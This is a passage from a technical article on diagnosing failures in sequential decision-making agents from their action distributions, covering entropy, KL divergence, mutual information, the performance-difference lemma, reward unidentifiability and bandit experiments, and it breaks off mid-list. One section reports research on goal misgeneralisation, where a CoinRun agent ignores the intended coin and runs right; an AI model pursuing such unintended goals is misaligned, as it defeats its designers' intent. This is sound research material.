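# Action-distribution analysis for diagnosing failures in sequential decision-making agents

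## What an action distribution is and how it is used to explain an agent

Action-distribution analysis is a way to diagnose failures in agents that make decisions in sequence, such as robot controllers, game-playing programs and language models that call tools to complete a task. An analyst collects the actions an agent takes, or the probabilities it assigns to possible actions, and infers from their pattern where the agent goes wrong. The analyst does not need access to the agent's internals, so the same measures apply to a small lookup table, a neural network and a commercial language model behind a web interface. Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards by trial and error, and from explainable reinforcement learning, in which researchers try to explain those agents' behavior.

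### A robot with six actions

Consider a robot in a small grid warehouse. At each step it takes one of six actions: wait, move north, south, east or west, or lift the shelf above it. The *state* is the situation it decides in, including its position, the positions of the shelves and other robots, and which shelf a customer has ordered. If its sensors cover only the neighbouring cells, the robot receives only part of the state, called an *observation*. Its *policy* is the rule, usually learned, that gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a|s). A deterministic policy maps each state to one action, while a stochastic policy maps it to a probability distribution over actions (Saulières, 2025, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*).

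The robot earns a *reward* of 1 when it brings an ordered shelf to the packing station, and 0 at every other step. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in one run. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, and the goal of training is to find a policy with a high expected return.

A *failure mode* is a recurring way of going wrong, such as a robot's policy stalling beneath a shelf in run after run, as opposed to a single incident. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction from a real case in which three grocery-picking robots collided and caused a massive fire. The robots habitually drove at each other at high speed and swerved at the last moment, and the paper is more concerned with explaining this habit than the collision.

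### Marginal and conditional distributions

The *marginal action distribution* is how often the agent chooses each action over a whole run or set of runs, whatever the state. The *conditional action distribution* is how likely the agent is to choose each action in a given state or kind of state. For a single state, it is the agent's policy in that state.

The two can come apart completely. Suppose that a robot makes 100 decisions, 10 of them directly beneath an ordered shelf. Robot A lifts on all 10 of those occasions and never elsewhere. Robot B lifts with probability 0.1 at every step, wherever it is. Both have a marginal lift rate of 10%, yet beneath an ordered shelf robot A lifts with probability 1 and robot B with probability 0.1. (Mutual information, a measure of how much the state tells one about the action, is zero for robot B.) The link between the two distributions is a weighted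 average:

p(a) = Σₛ d(s) π(a|s)

Here d(s) is the state visitation distribution, the share of time the agent spends in state s. For robot A the sum is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, and for robot B it is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1.

Under the same formula, the marginal action distribution can also change while the policy stays the same. If orders double and robot A now spends 20 of its 100 decisions beneath an ordered shelf, its marginal lift rate doubles to 20%. A change in a bar chart of actions may therefore come from a change in the warehouse rather than in the robot's policy.

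### Sampled actions, action probabilities and access

Each action an observer logs is one draw from the agent's conditional distribution, so an analyst can estimate that distribution by sampling repeatedly in the same state and dividing the count of each action by the number of draws. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) uses this estimator on language models whose providers return text without probabilities, which it listed as including Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude at the time. The estimate is noisy. After 100 draws, the estimate for an action with a true probability of 0.1 has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03, and an action with a true probability of 0.01 has about a 37% chance of never appearing (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Repeated sampling also requires returning the agent to the same state. A simulator can reload the state, and a language model can be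 given the same context again, but a working warehouse rarely returns to exactly the same state, so the analyst has to pool similar ones.

Reading the probabilities directly removes the sampling noise, but it takes more access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels:

- With black-box access an evaluator can query the model and examine its outputs.
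- Grey-box access adds a limited view inside, such as input embeddings, some activations, or log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens, the word-pieces in which it writes).
- White-box access is full access, including activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune the model.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) also classifies sampling probabilities as grey-box access. Action-distribution analysis can therefore be done with black-box access and becomes more precise with the mildest form of grey-box access, neither of which includes the weights.

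Grey-box access is often partial. Some interfaces return only the few most likely tokens, and the number varies by provider. *Diff Mining* (2026), which presents a method for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version through their next-token outputs, notes that little can be compared if an interface returns only the top five tokens and the two models' top fives barely overlap. For a language-model agent, one action usually spans several tokens, so the action's probability is found by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If a tool's name consists of two tokens, the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.8 given the first, the agent calls that tool with probability 0.72.

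### How evaluation can hide the probabilities

Suppose the robot's policy gives east a probability of 0.51 and west 0.49 at a junction. If the robot samples from its policy, 1,000 visits to the junction produce about 510 moves east and 490 west. Many evaluations instead take the most likely action every time, which for a language model means setting the sampling temperature to zero. The robot then moves east on all 1,000 visits, and the log looks as if the agent were certain.

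Suppose a policy assigns a probability of 0.51 to moving east and 0.49 to moving west in a given state, and the agent always takes the most likely action. The log for that state will show only east, just as it would if the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01. If a training update changes the probabilities to 0.49 and 0.51, the log will show only west, although the policy has barely changed. Readers of an action log therefore need to know how the actions were selected. If the agent always took the most likely action, the action frequencies in a single state don't show how close the decision was.

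### Policy entropy and KL divergence

*Policy entropy* reduces the conditional distribution in a state to one number, which measures how spread out the probabilities are:

H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

Entropy calculated with base-2 logarithms is measured in bits. If, in a given state, the robot moves east with probability 0.5, north with 0.25 and south with 0.25, and never takes its other three actions, the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. The maximum for six actions is log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits, when all are equally likely, and the minimum is zero, when one action is certain. The near-tie of 0.51 and 0.49 has an entropy of 0.9997 bits, but an analyst who calculated it from the record of most likely actions would get zero.

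Entropy measures how spread out the action distribution is, not whether the favoured action is good. A robot that always waits and a robot that always takes the best action both have zero entropy.

*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one distribution lies from another, and so allows a comparison with a *reference policy*, such as a known good algorithm, an expert or an earlier version of the same agent:

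D(π ‖ π_ref) = Σₐ π(a|s) log [π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)]

If the reference policy gives east, north, south and lift a probability of 0.25 each in the same state, east contributes 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.5 bits to the divergence. North and south contribute nothing because their probabilities are the same under both policies, and lift contributes nothing because its probability under the robot's policy is zero, so the total divergence is 0.5 bits.

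If the two policies are swapped, the divergence becomes infinite, because the reference policy lifts a quarter of the time and the robot never does, which makes the lift term 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0). This asymmetry is useful for diagnosis because the divergence measured from the reference's side is most sensitive to actions the robot has dropped altogether, whereas those actions add nothing when it is measured from the robot's side. When probabilities are estimated from counts, an action that merely failed to appear in the sample also gets a probability of zero, so analysts commonly add a small amount to every count to keep the result finite.

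Published divergence figures do not all use the same direction. In their 2023 paper on multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), *On Diagnostics for Understanding Agent Training Behaviour in Cooperative MARL*, Khlifi, Singh and colleagues measure the divergence of the current policy from the old one, whereas Rachum and colleagues write it from the old policy to the new.

### The procedure

Suppose the warehouse robot delivers too few shelves. The analyst has a log of 1,000 of the robot's decisions and a hand-written planner that does the job reliably.

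1. Fix the set of actions, and group those whose differences do not matter. The four moves might count as one action. Grouping can also bury the fault, since a robot that turns east where it should turn west looks perfectly normal once every turn is a "move". With language-model agents this step takes real work, because the same search can appear in dozens of wordings.
2. Choose the states. Here the analyst picks out the 100 logged decisions that the robot made directly beneath an ordered shelf.
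3. Count the actions in those states, or read off their probabilities. The robot lifted 40 times, waited 55 times and moved away 5 times.
4. Compare the result with a reference policy in the same states. The planner would have lifted in 98 of the 100, and in the other 900 states it nearly always agrees with the robot. Two separate runs would make a poorer comparison, because they would mix differences in policy with differences in where each agent happened to go.
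5. Split the result by state or by time. In 60 of the 100 states another robot stood in the next cell, and there the robot lifted only twice. In the remaining 40 it lifted 38 times.
6. State a hypothesis about the fault that the next step could refute: the presence of a neighbouring robot suppresses lifting.
7. Test it by an intervention. The analyst reloads some of the 60 states in the simulator, removes the neighbour, leaves everything else alone and measures the lift rate again.

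A different intervention would force the robot to lift and then let the run continue. This would test whether the delivery fails because the robot doesn't lift, but it wouldn't show why the robot doesn't lift.

Choosing which states to analyse can be very difficult, as Rachum and colleagues acknowledge. They measure a behaviour as an average of action probabilities over a fixed set of observations, and suggest taking those observations from the runs of a reference policy or from stored training data, or choosing them by hand. In one of their examples, a driving agent overtakes another car. If an analyst checks for a left turn 20 metres behind that car, a policy that prefers to pull out at 10 metres will get a misleadingly low score. They also warn that a policy may have arbitrary action probabilities for observations it never meets, because repeated training has not pushed those probabilities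 towards sensible values. Taking states from the planner's runs carries this risk. The robot's own runs avoid it, but they provide no evidence about lifting if the robot never reaches a shelf.

Khlifi and colleagues followed most of these steps in a simulated warehouse where several robots cooperate. Algorithms in the Q-learning family, which learn a value for each action in each state, learned almost nothing there, and earlier researchers had attributed this to scarce rewards. Khlifi and colleagues compared the action use of one such algorithm with that of a successful algorithm of another type. Only the successful one relied heavily on a single action. They hypothesized that the stored experience used to train Q-learning contains too few examples of that action in the relevant states. They did not test whether altering the stored experience improved performance, so the explanation remains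 a plausible guess.

Their measure passes the raw action counts through a softmax, which exponentiates each count and then rescales the results to sum to one. Counts of 12 and 10 become 88% and 12%, whereas plain proportions would be 55% and 45%. Anyone who reuses the formula can therefore see which action dominates, but not reliably by how much.

### Its place in explainable reinforcement learning

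Saulières sorts more than 250 papers into three groups by what they explain: the agent's whole policy, a particular sequence of interactions (a trajectory), or a single action in a given situation. Rachum and colleagues merged this scheme with those of two other surveys, which added the agent's objective and its learning process. They count 192 papers that explain policies, 105 that explain single actions, 17 that explain the learning process, 11 that explain trajectories, and 3 that explain objectives.

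The action distribution in one state can help explain a single decision, distributions over many states describe a policy, and distributions from successive versions of an agent record its training. Action distributions also show patterns across decisions that explanations of single decisions leave out. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music service that plays the same song, Europe's *The Final Countdown*, in answer to 10% of all requests. Each choice may be defensible by itself, so explaining any one of them would not reveal that the service plays the song too often.

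A second common division, which *TREX* (2026) also follows, is between intrinsic explanations, where the agent has a readable form such as a decision tree, and post-hoc explanations, which researchers produce after training an opaque agent. Action-distribution analysis is post-hoc. It is also what Saulières calls model-agnostic, meaning that it treats the agent as a black box and works from observed behaviour. It therefore gives a *behavioural explanation* rather than an *internal explanation*, which is built from weights, activations or gradients. Both kinds of explanation can take the same form. A saliency map, for instance, highlights the parts of an image on which a decision depends. Researchers can make one internally, by tracing gradients back through the network, or behaviourally, by blurring patches of the image and recording how the action probabilities change.

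In the survey, Saulières files plots of action probabilities under "Inspection", a group of two papers. The group is part of visual analysis, which has ten papers and is the least studied of four ways to explain a policy. The survey includes papers only through 2024, and it would miss cases where engineers look at action counts while debugging but don't call the result an explanation. A more serious problem for the whole field is that only 55 of the 238 papers Saulières places directly within explainable reinforcement learning compare their explanations with those of another method, so there is little basis for saying that one approach diagnoses faults better than another.

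### What a diagnosis has to deliver

In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) reduce practitioners' questions about agents that act over many steps to "what failed, where, and why". They treat the whole trajectory as the unit of explanation because small errors may accumulate and make a run go wrong even when each step looks reasonable.

Comparing the warehouse robot with the planner shows *what* it does wrong, which is to wait when it should lift. Splitting the counts by state shows *where* it does this, which is beneath an ordered shelf with another robot alongside. Researchers call this second step *localisation*. The action record gives both answers, provided that the reference policy is sound and the log covers the right states.

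An analyst can seldom tell from the action record alone why an agent fails. Rachum and colleagues list several possible reasons: the agent may receive too little information about its surroundings, it may have met a situation unlike those in its training, or the rewards may have made the behaviour worthwhile. The robot might wait because its sensors cannot distinguish a parked neighbour from a moving one, because it trained alone, or because its designers penalised collisions so heavily that waiting yields a higher reward. Any of these faults could produce the same 2 lifts in 60. Removing the neighbour in the simulator would raise the lift rate in all three cases, so this test can confirm that the neighbour triggers the waiting but cannot show why. To separate the causes, the analyst would have to give the robot better sensors, train it with neighbours present or lower the penalty, and see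 which change restores the lifts.

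## What action distributions can and cannot reveal in principle

Some limits of action-distribution analysis come from having too little logged data, but others would remain even with unlimited data. A task with two states and two actions is enough to show the most basic of these.

### Three policies with the same action counts

Suppose an agent encounters two states, X and Y, equally often, and chooses between two actions, L and R. L is correct in X and R is correct in Y. Policy A always chooses correctly, policy B chooses at random, and policy C always chooses wrongly. Each picks L half the time, so all three have the same marginal action distribution, (0.5, 0.5).

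*Mutual information*, which was zero for the warehouse robot that lifted equally often everywhere, is the difference between two entropies:

I(S;A) = H(A) − H(A|S)

In this formula, S is the state and A is the action (not policy A). H(A) is the entropy of the marginal action distribution, which is 1 bit for all three policies. H(A|S) is the policy entropy averaged over states, weighted by how often each occurs. Under policies A and C, the state determines the action, so H(A|S) is 0 and the mutual information is 1 bit. Under policy B, the action is independent of the state, so H(A|S) is 1 bit and the mutual information is 0. The table adds a policy D, which always picks L.

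| Policy | Chance of L in X | Chance of L in Y | L overall | Average policy entropy | Mutual information | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 bits | 1 bit | 100% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 50% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0% |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 50% |

Mutual information separates policy A from policy D, although both have zero policy entropy. It cannot separate A from C, because swapping the labels L and R turns one policy into the other and leaves every entropy unchanged. An analyst can tell A and C apart only by knowing how good the actions are, either from the rewards or from a trusted reference policy.

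In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) used the same identity to study the reasoning that language-model agents write before each action. They trained small models, mostly with 3 billion parameters, on tasks such as box-pushing puzzles and web shopping. In many runs, the reasoning still varied when the input was the same, but it no longer depended on the input. They call this template collapse, and entropy does not detect it. To estimate mutual information, they computed how probable each piece of reasoning was under every prompt in the batch and checked whether it was most probable under the prompt that had produced it. Under complete collapse, this happens only by chance, or 1.56% of the time with 64 prompts.

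Across training runs with different settings, the best mutual-information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, while the entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. The 0.39 correlation is moderate, and a measure that gives policies A and C the same score can hardly track success closely. These correlations were also measured on reasoning text, whereas a robot experiment with planted faults, covered later, measured mutual information on actions.

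Mutual information is easy to overestimate from a short log. If every state in the log occurs only once, each state appears to determine its action, and even policy B looks perfectly responsive. For an agent that ignores its state, the true value is zero, but the expected estimate is roughly (number of states − 1) × (number of actions − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits, where N is the number of independent decisions. With 50 states, six actions and 1,000 decisions, that is about 0.18 bits. An analyst can shuffle the logged actions among the states, recalculate, and subtract the result as a baseline.

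### How a loss divides among states

Policies A and C differ in how good their actions are. Reinforcement-learning researchers express this as the *advantage* of an action, which is the expected return from taking that action and then following a given policy, minus the expected return from following that policy from the start.

Adv(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an identity that links advantages to the gap in return between any two policies. They needed it to show how good a policy their training algorithm would find, and it is now known as the performance-difference lemma. Written for an agent π and a reference policy π_ref, it reads:

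J(π_ref) − J(π) = −[1/(1−γ)] Σₛ d_π(s) Σₐ π(a|s) Adv_ref(s,a)

- J is the expected return from the start of a run, so the left side is what the agent loses by comparison with the reference.
- γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes a reward t steps away count for γᵗ of its value. The factor 1/(1−γ) turns an average per step into a total for the run; with γ = 0.99 it is 100.
- d_π(s) and π(a|s) are the agent's state visitation distribution and its policy, as before, with later visits discounted in the same way as later rewards.
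- Adv_ref(s,a) is the advantage of that action when the reference policy takes over afterwards. It is negative for an action that is worse than what the reference would have done, and the minus sign in front turns it into a loss.

The loss therefore splits exactly into one term per state-action pair, each the product of a visitation, an action probability and an advantage. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) describes the lemma similarly, as a decomposition of one policy's improvement over another into advantage and visitation.

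An action record can be used to estimate state visitation and action probabilities, but not advantages, so counts alone can overstate or understate how much a deviation matters. If the planner always passes a pillar on the left and the robot always passes it on the right, the KL divergence there is infinite, but the loss is zero if both routes take equally long. A deviation that occurs once in a thousand visits can account for most of the loss if it makes the run fail.

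It is easiest to see why the identity holds in the version for runs of fixed length, which *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) derives as part of a proof. If the agent makes the first t decisions of a run and the reference makes the rest, moving the handover one step later changes the expected result by the advantage of one more decision by the agent. As the handover moves from the start of the run to the end, these changes add up to the gap in expected result between the two policies.

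The run could equally start with the reference and hand over to the agent. *Dual Approximation Policy Optimization* (2024) gives the lemma in both directions. The two directions have the same total but divide it differently among states.

Take a run in which the warehouse robot makes two important decisions. The planner goes east at a junction, lifts the ordered shelf in the east aisle and always delivers it. The robot goes east with probability 0.8, and in the east aisle it lifts with probability 0.9 and otherwise waits and misses the delivery. If it goes west it reaches a dead end. From there the planner would turn back and still deliver in time half the time, whereas the robot waits until the run ends. The robot thus delivers in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of runs and loses 0.28 against the planner. (There is no discounting here, so the factor 1/(1−γ) drops out, and visitation is the probability of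 reaching each state.)

| State | Robot's deviation | Loss if the planner takes over afterwards | Loss if the robot stays in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | Goes west, 20% | 1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 1 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
| East aisle | Waits, 10% | 0.8 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.08 | 1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 |
| West aisle | Waits, 100% | 0.2 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0 × 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Total | | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The middle column of losses uses the states the robot visits, and the right-hand column uses the states the planner visits. Going west produces a loss of 0.5 if the planner then takes over, and 0.9 if the robot continues. The planner never enters the west aisle, so the right-hand column counts the whole loss from that detour at the junction. Correcting the junction alone would raise the delivery rate from 72% to 90%, a gain of 0.18, while correcting the west aisle alone would raise it to 82%, a gain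 of 0.10. A published breakdown of losses by state should therefore specify both the states used and the policy that continues the run.

### Why an early error can surface late

Ranking the robot's states by how often it departs from the planner puts the west aisle first at 100%, followed by the junction at 20% and the east aisle at 10%. But the robot is in the west aisle only because of its earlier mistake, and if it was trained on good runs, it may have had no examples of how to get out.

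Ross and colleagues quantify this for agents that learn by imitating an expert. Suppose such an agent errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and a run lasts T steps. If errors did not affect later states, the expected number of errors per run would be Tε. But a single error can take the agent to a state unlike any in the expert's demonstrations, where it may err on every remaining step. Since the first error can occur at any of T steps and cause errors on up to T steps, the expected number can reach T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is up to 10 errors per run rather than 0.1. This is a worst case, but Ross and colleagues cite tasks in which errors do grow this way.

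The growth is milder when ε is the error rate in the states that the agent itself visits. The extra cost is then at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over afterward. This u is small when the expert can recover within a few steps, but it may be as large as T when a wrong step is irrecoverable, in which case the improvement disappears. The training method DAgger follows from this result. It runs the learned policy, records the states it reaches, asks the expert what to do in them, and retrains on all the data collected so far. The diagnostic procedure described earlier uses the same kind of query to compare an agent with a reference in the agent's own states, but it does no retraining.

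An agent may also never visit the states where a better action would help most. Suppose a robot never approaches the ordered shelf and would not lift it if it did. Approaching the shelf would gain nothing, because the robot would then fail to lift it, so no single change to its current actions looks worthwhile. Lifting it would gain a great deal, but only in a state the robot never visits. Kakade and Langford call this a "measure mismatch". Their bound allows a gap to the optimal policy of up to ε/(1−γ) times the largest ratio, over all states, of the optimal policy's visitation to the agent's, where ε is an upper limit on the average gain available from better actions in the states the agent visits.

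That ratio can become enormous. In a two-state task that Kakade and Langford simulated, the agent initially spent 20% of its time in one of the states. A standard training method made it more likely to stay in the other state, and the share of time spent in the first fell as low as 10⁻⁷. At that rate, a log of a million steps would contain an average of 0.1 visits to the first state. If the optimal policy spent 20% of its time there, the ratio would be 2 million and the bound would guarantee nothing. Using the planner's values avoids this problem in the warehouse, because the planner would lift the shelf, so each failure to walk towards it counts as a loss. An analyst without a competent reference has to start the agent in states that it would not reach on its own.

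### Rare failures

If a fault affects only states where the agent spends 1% of its time, and doesn't change how often the agent visits each state, it can shift the marginal probability of any action by at most 0.01, because the other 99% of the weighted average stays the same. If an action normally makes up 10% of the log, its frequency over 1,000 independent decisions has a standard error of 0.0095, about as large as the biggest shift the fault could cause. To detect a rise from 10% to 11% with 80% power at the 5% significance level, the analyst would need two logs of nearly 15,000 independent decisions each.

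Looking for the fault itself takes fewer observations, provided that the analyst would recognise it. The chance of missing a 1% fault in n independent visits is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this has to fall to 0.05 or below:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

If 1% of visits are to affected states and the agent always misbehaves there, an analyst needs 299 independent visits for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. If the agent misbehaves on only one in ten of its visits to those states, the overall rate drops to 0.1% and the requirement rises to 2,995. If 299 visits show no misbehavior, the analyst can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, but not that the fault is absent.

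These figures assume independent visits, but the steps of one trajectory are not independent. Ross and colleagues point out that each action affects what the agent observes next, which violates the usual statistical assumption that observations are independent draws from one distribution. A robot that waits beneath a shelf for 100 steps produces 100 log entries from one encounter. Suppose that 1% of warehouse layouts trigger the fault and that the layout stays fixed throughout a run. Ten runs of 100 steps give 1,000 log entries but only ten independent chances to see the fault. The probability of seeing it at least once is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, whereas the formula with n = 1,000 gives more than 99.99%. In such a case the analyst should count runs rather than steps.

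Besides adding more runs, the analyst can choose which states to sample. Kakade and Langford assume access to a "restart distribution", which lets the experimenter start the agent in states drawn from any chosen distribution. If each restart has a 50% chance of placing the agent in an affected state, and the fault appears on every visit, five restarts give a 97% chance of seeing it. However, the analyst must already suspect which states matter, and the resulting frequencies no longer show how often the fault occurs in ordinary use.

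### Policies that act alike and differ inside

Even a complete, noiseless action record leaves some questions open. In 2001, Leo Breiman described the Rashomon effect, in which many models fit the same data about equally well but rely on different variables. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) looked for a stricter version in agents, where policies have exactly the same behaviour but different internal structure.

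Gross and colleagues used a simulated taxi that must carry passengers without running out of fuel. The taxi has six actions and observes ten features, including its position, fuel level and number of completed jobs. They calculated an optimal policy for completing five jobs and recorded its action in every state. They then trained 100 neural networks to copy those actions, changing only the random seed. Comparing sampled runs could have missed rare differences, so they used a model checker, a program that works out every state a policy can reach and the probability of each transition. Of the 100 networks, 82 behaved identically and completed five jobs with probability 1. The other 18 fell into nine further groups, all with a probability below 1.

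Gross and colleagues used gradient-based saliency as their only internal measure of the 82 networks, and found that the networks ranked the features differently. The differences are fairly modest in the rankings that the paper prints, where the same feature is always first, another is always fifth, and fuel is always second or third. Some of the reordering may also reflect near-ties, since ranks don't show how close the scores were.

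The practical consequences appeared when Gross and colleagues tested five of the matching policies, which had different rankings, on more jobs. At six jobs, three still succeeded with probability 1, while the other two succeeded with probabilities of 0.875 and 0.5. At seven jobs, the probabilities were 1, 0.94, 0.176, 0 and 0. Only one policy could complete eight jobs, with a probability of 0.23, and none could complete nine.

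An analyst with the full five-job record could not have predicted which taxi would fail at seven jobs. But the policies took different actions in states that the five-job task never reached, and a behavioural test that included those states revealed the difference. The experiment therefore shows the limits of testing only the five-job states more clearly than it shows a limit of behavioural evidence in general. Gross and colleagues also did not establish that the saliency rankings would have predicted the failures. They leave the link between feature rankings and particular task changes to future work.

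### Reward functions that behaviour cannot separate

Even complete knowledge of an agent's policy does not by itself reveal what the agent is trying to achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a person's policy as the product of a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into actions and includes any biases and mistakes. They proved that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. An observer therefore cannot use the agent's actions to rule out any reward function without assuming something about how rational the agent is.

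Policy C, for example, always chooses wrongly. It might be perfectly maximising a reward for wrong answers, perfectly minimising a reward for right ones, or following a fixed rule without any preference. All three explanations predict the same action in each state, so observing the agent in more states would not distinguish them.

Preferring the simplest account does not settle which planner and reward function produced a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. A few extra instructions that apply the planner to the reward turn any such program into one for the policy, so no account can be much simpler than the policy itself. Accounts that look absurd come close to this minimum, such as a planner that maximises its immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does. Reversing both the planner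 and the reward also adds almost nothing to the length, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite.

The argument depends on a reasonable choice of programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that the account most people would accept is more complex than the absurd ones, but they give only qualitative reasons for this. They conclude that observers need normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that observation alone cannot supply these.

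An engineer who wrote an agent's reward function and chose its training algorithm can use that knowledge to narrow down which goals the agent may have learned, but not to determine which one it did learn.

### Goals that separate only on changed levels

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and avoids obstacles to reach a coin, which earns a reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. They call this failure goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the intended reward.

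On the training levels, the goals "get the coin", "go to the wall" and "move right" all lead to the same actions. Measuring the mutual information between the coin's position and the agent's actions would not have helped either, because the position never varied and so carried no information about the actions of any policy, even one that sought the coin. Distinguishing the goals required levels where they lead to different actions.

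To separate the two remaining explanations, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent passed through it and kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. The agent's critic, a component that estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest values to states just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have wrongly expected it to stop at the wall.

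Success rates are also a poor guide to an agent's goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up named after the game, an agent trained in the standard way collected a moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, because a player running to the right often hits the coin by accident. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving to the right past it. Its small lead could reflect greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

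Unlike Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, this one can be solved with a wider range of situations. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent went after the coin far more reliably on the changed levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that training with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to handle coins anywhere in the level.

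### Whether a diagnosis needs the goal

An engineer could answer that most of these puzzles have little bearing on repairs. To fix the warehouse robot, the engineer needs to know that it waits beneath an ordered shelf when another robot is alongside, but not whether it "wants" to wait. Telling policy A from policy C requires the reward the designer intended, which the designer can write down. The performance-difference lemma also uses the designer's reward to calculate advantages. Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't affect that calculation, because it concerns the reward an observer should attribute to the agent.

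CoinRun supports this reply. The agent failed when the coin was not at the end of the level, and knowing this was enough to suggest moving the coin in some training levels. That remedy would have been worth trying whether the agent had learned to move right or to reach the wall.

The reply is much weaker when someone has to predict what an agent will do in an untested situation. "Move right" and "go to the wall" describe the agent's behavior on ordinary levels equally well, but they lead to different predictions when the agent can walk through the wall. To find out which is right, an engineer has to test the agent in the new situation or find evidence outside the action record, for instance in the agent's internals.

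## Bandit experiments in which the best action is known

A *multi-armed bandit* is a task in which an agent repeatedly chooses among the same few actions, each of which gives a random reward whose average the agent does not know. Researchers call the actions *arms*, after the slot machines known as "one-armed bandits". In the simplest version, arm a gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability μₐ and 0 otherwise. In each of T rounds, the agent pulls one arm and sees only that arm's reward. It therefore has to balance *exploration*, pulling an arm to learn more about it, against *exploitation*, pulling the arm that looks best so far.

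### Why bandits suit diagnosis

The experimenter sets the payout probabilities and so knows which arm is best, which is the kind of knowledge an analyst needs to tell policy A from policy C. In a bandit, the number of times an agent pulls each arm also determines its *regret*, the expected reward it gives up by not pulling the best arm in every round:

Regret = Σₐ Nₐ (μ* − μₐ)

Here Nₐ is the number of pulls of arm a, and μ* is the best arm's probability of giving a reward. The formula is the performance-difference lemma for a task with one state and no discounting. If the best of five arms gives a reward with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4, an agent that pulls the best arm in 30 of 100 rounds has a regret of 70 × 0.2 = 14.

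A bandit has only one state, so a shift in the action counts cannot come from a change in the states the agent visits. That was the cause in the warehouse when orders doubled. The counts can still shift in a bandit because a good agent's choices depend on its record of past rewards, which changes from round to round.

### Greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling

Researchers usually compare an agent with standard bandit algorithms. The *greedy* algorithm pulls each arm once, then always pulls the one with the highest average reward. It can permanently abandon the best arm. In the five-armed example, the best arm gives no reward on its first pull with probability 0.4, and at least one of the other four gives a reward with probability 1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.87. Both happen in about 35% of runs. The best arm's average is then 0, while the other arm's average stays above 0 even if it never gives another reward,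 so the algorithm never returns to the best arm.

*UCB* (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to each arm's average reward and pulls the arm with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as the arm is pulled more, and one common version sets it to √(1/n) after n pulls. An arm with an average of 0.6 over 25 pulls scores 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, and an arm with an average of 0.4 over 4 pulls scores 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. UCB pulls the second arm, which could still be the better one after so few pulls.

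*Thompson sampling* keeps a probability distribution over each arm's payout rate, draws one value from each distribution, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. An arm with few pulls has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces the highest draw even if its average is low. For both UCB and Thompson sampling, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the share of wrong pulls shrinks towards zero.

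### Three statistics and a short trace

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, tested whether language models explore when the prompt contains only the task description and the history of pulls. Every round costs one query to the model, so they could afford few runs, and with few runs the rewards were too noisy to separate good agents from bad ones. They therefore used statistics based on the actions:

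- SuffFailFreq(t) is the share of runs in which the agent never pulls the best arm from round t to the end. They call such a run a *suffix failure*, and usually set t to half the length of the run.
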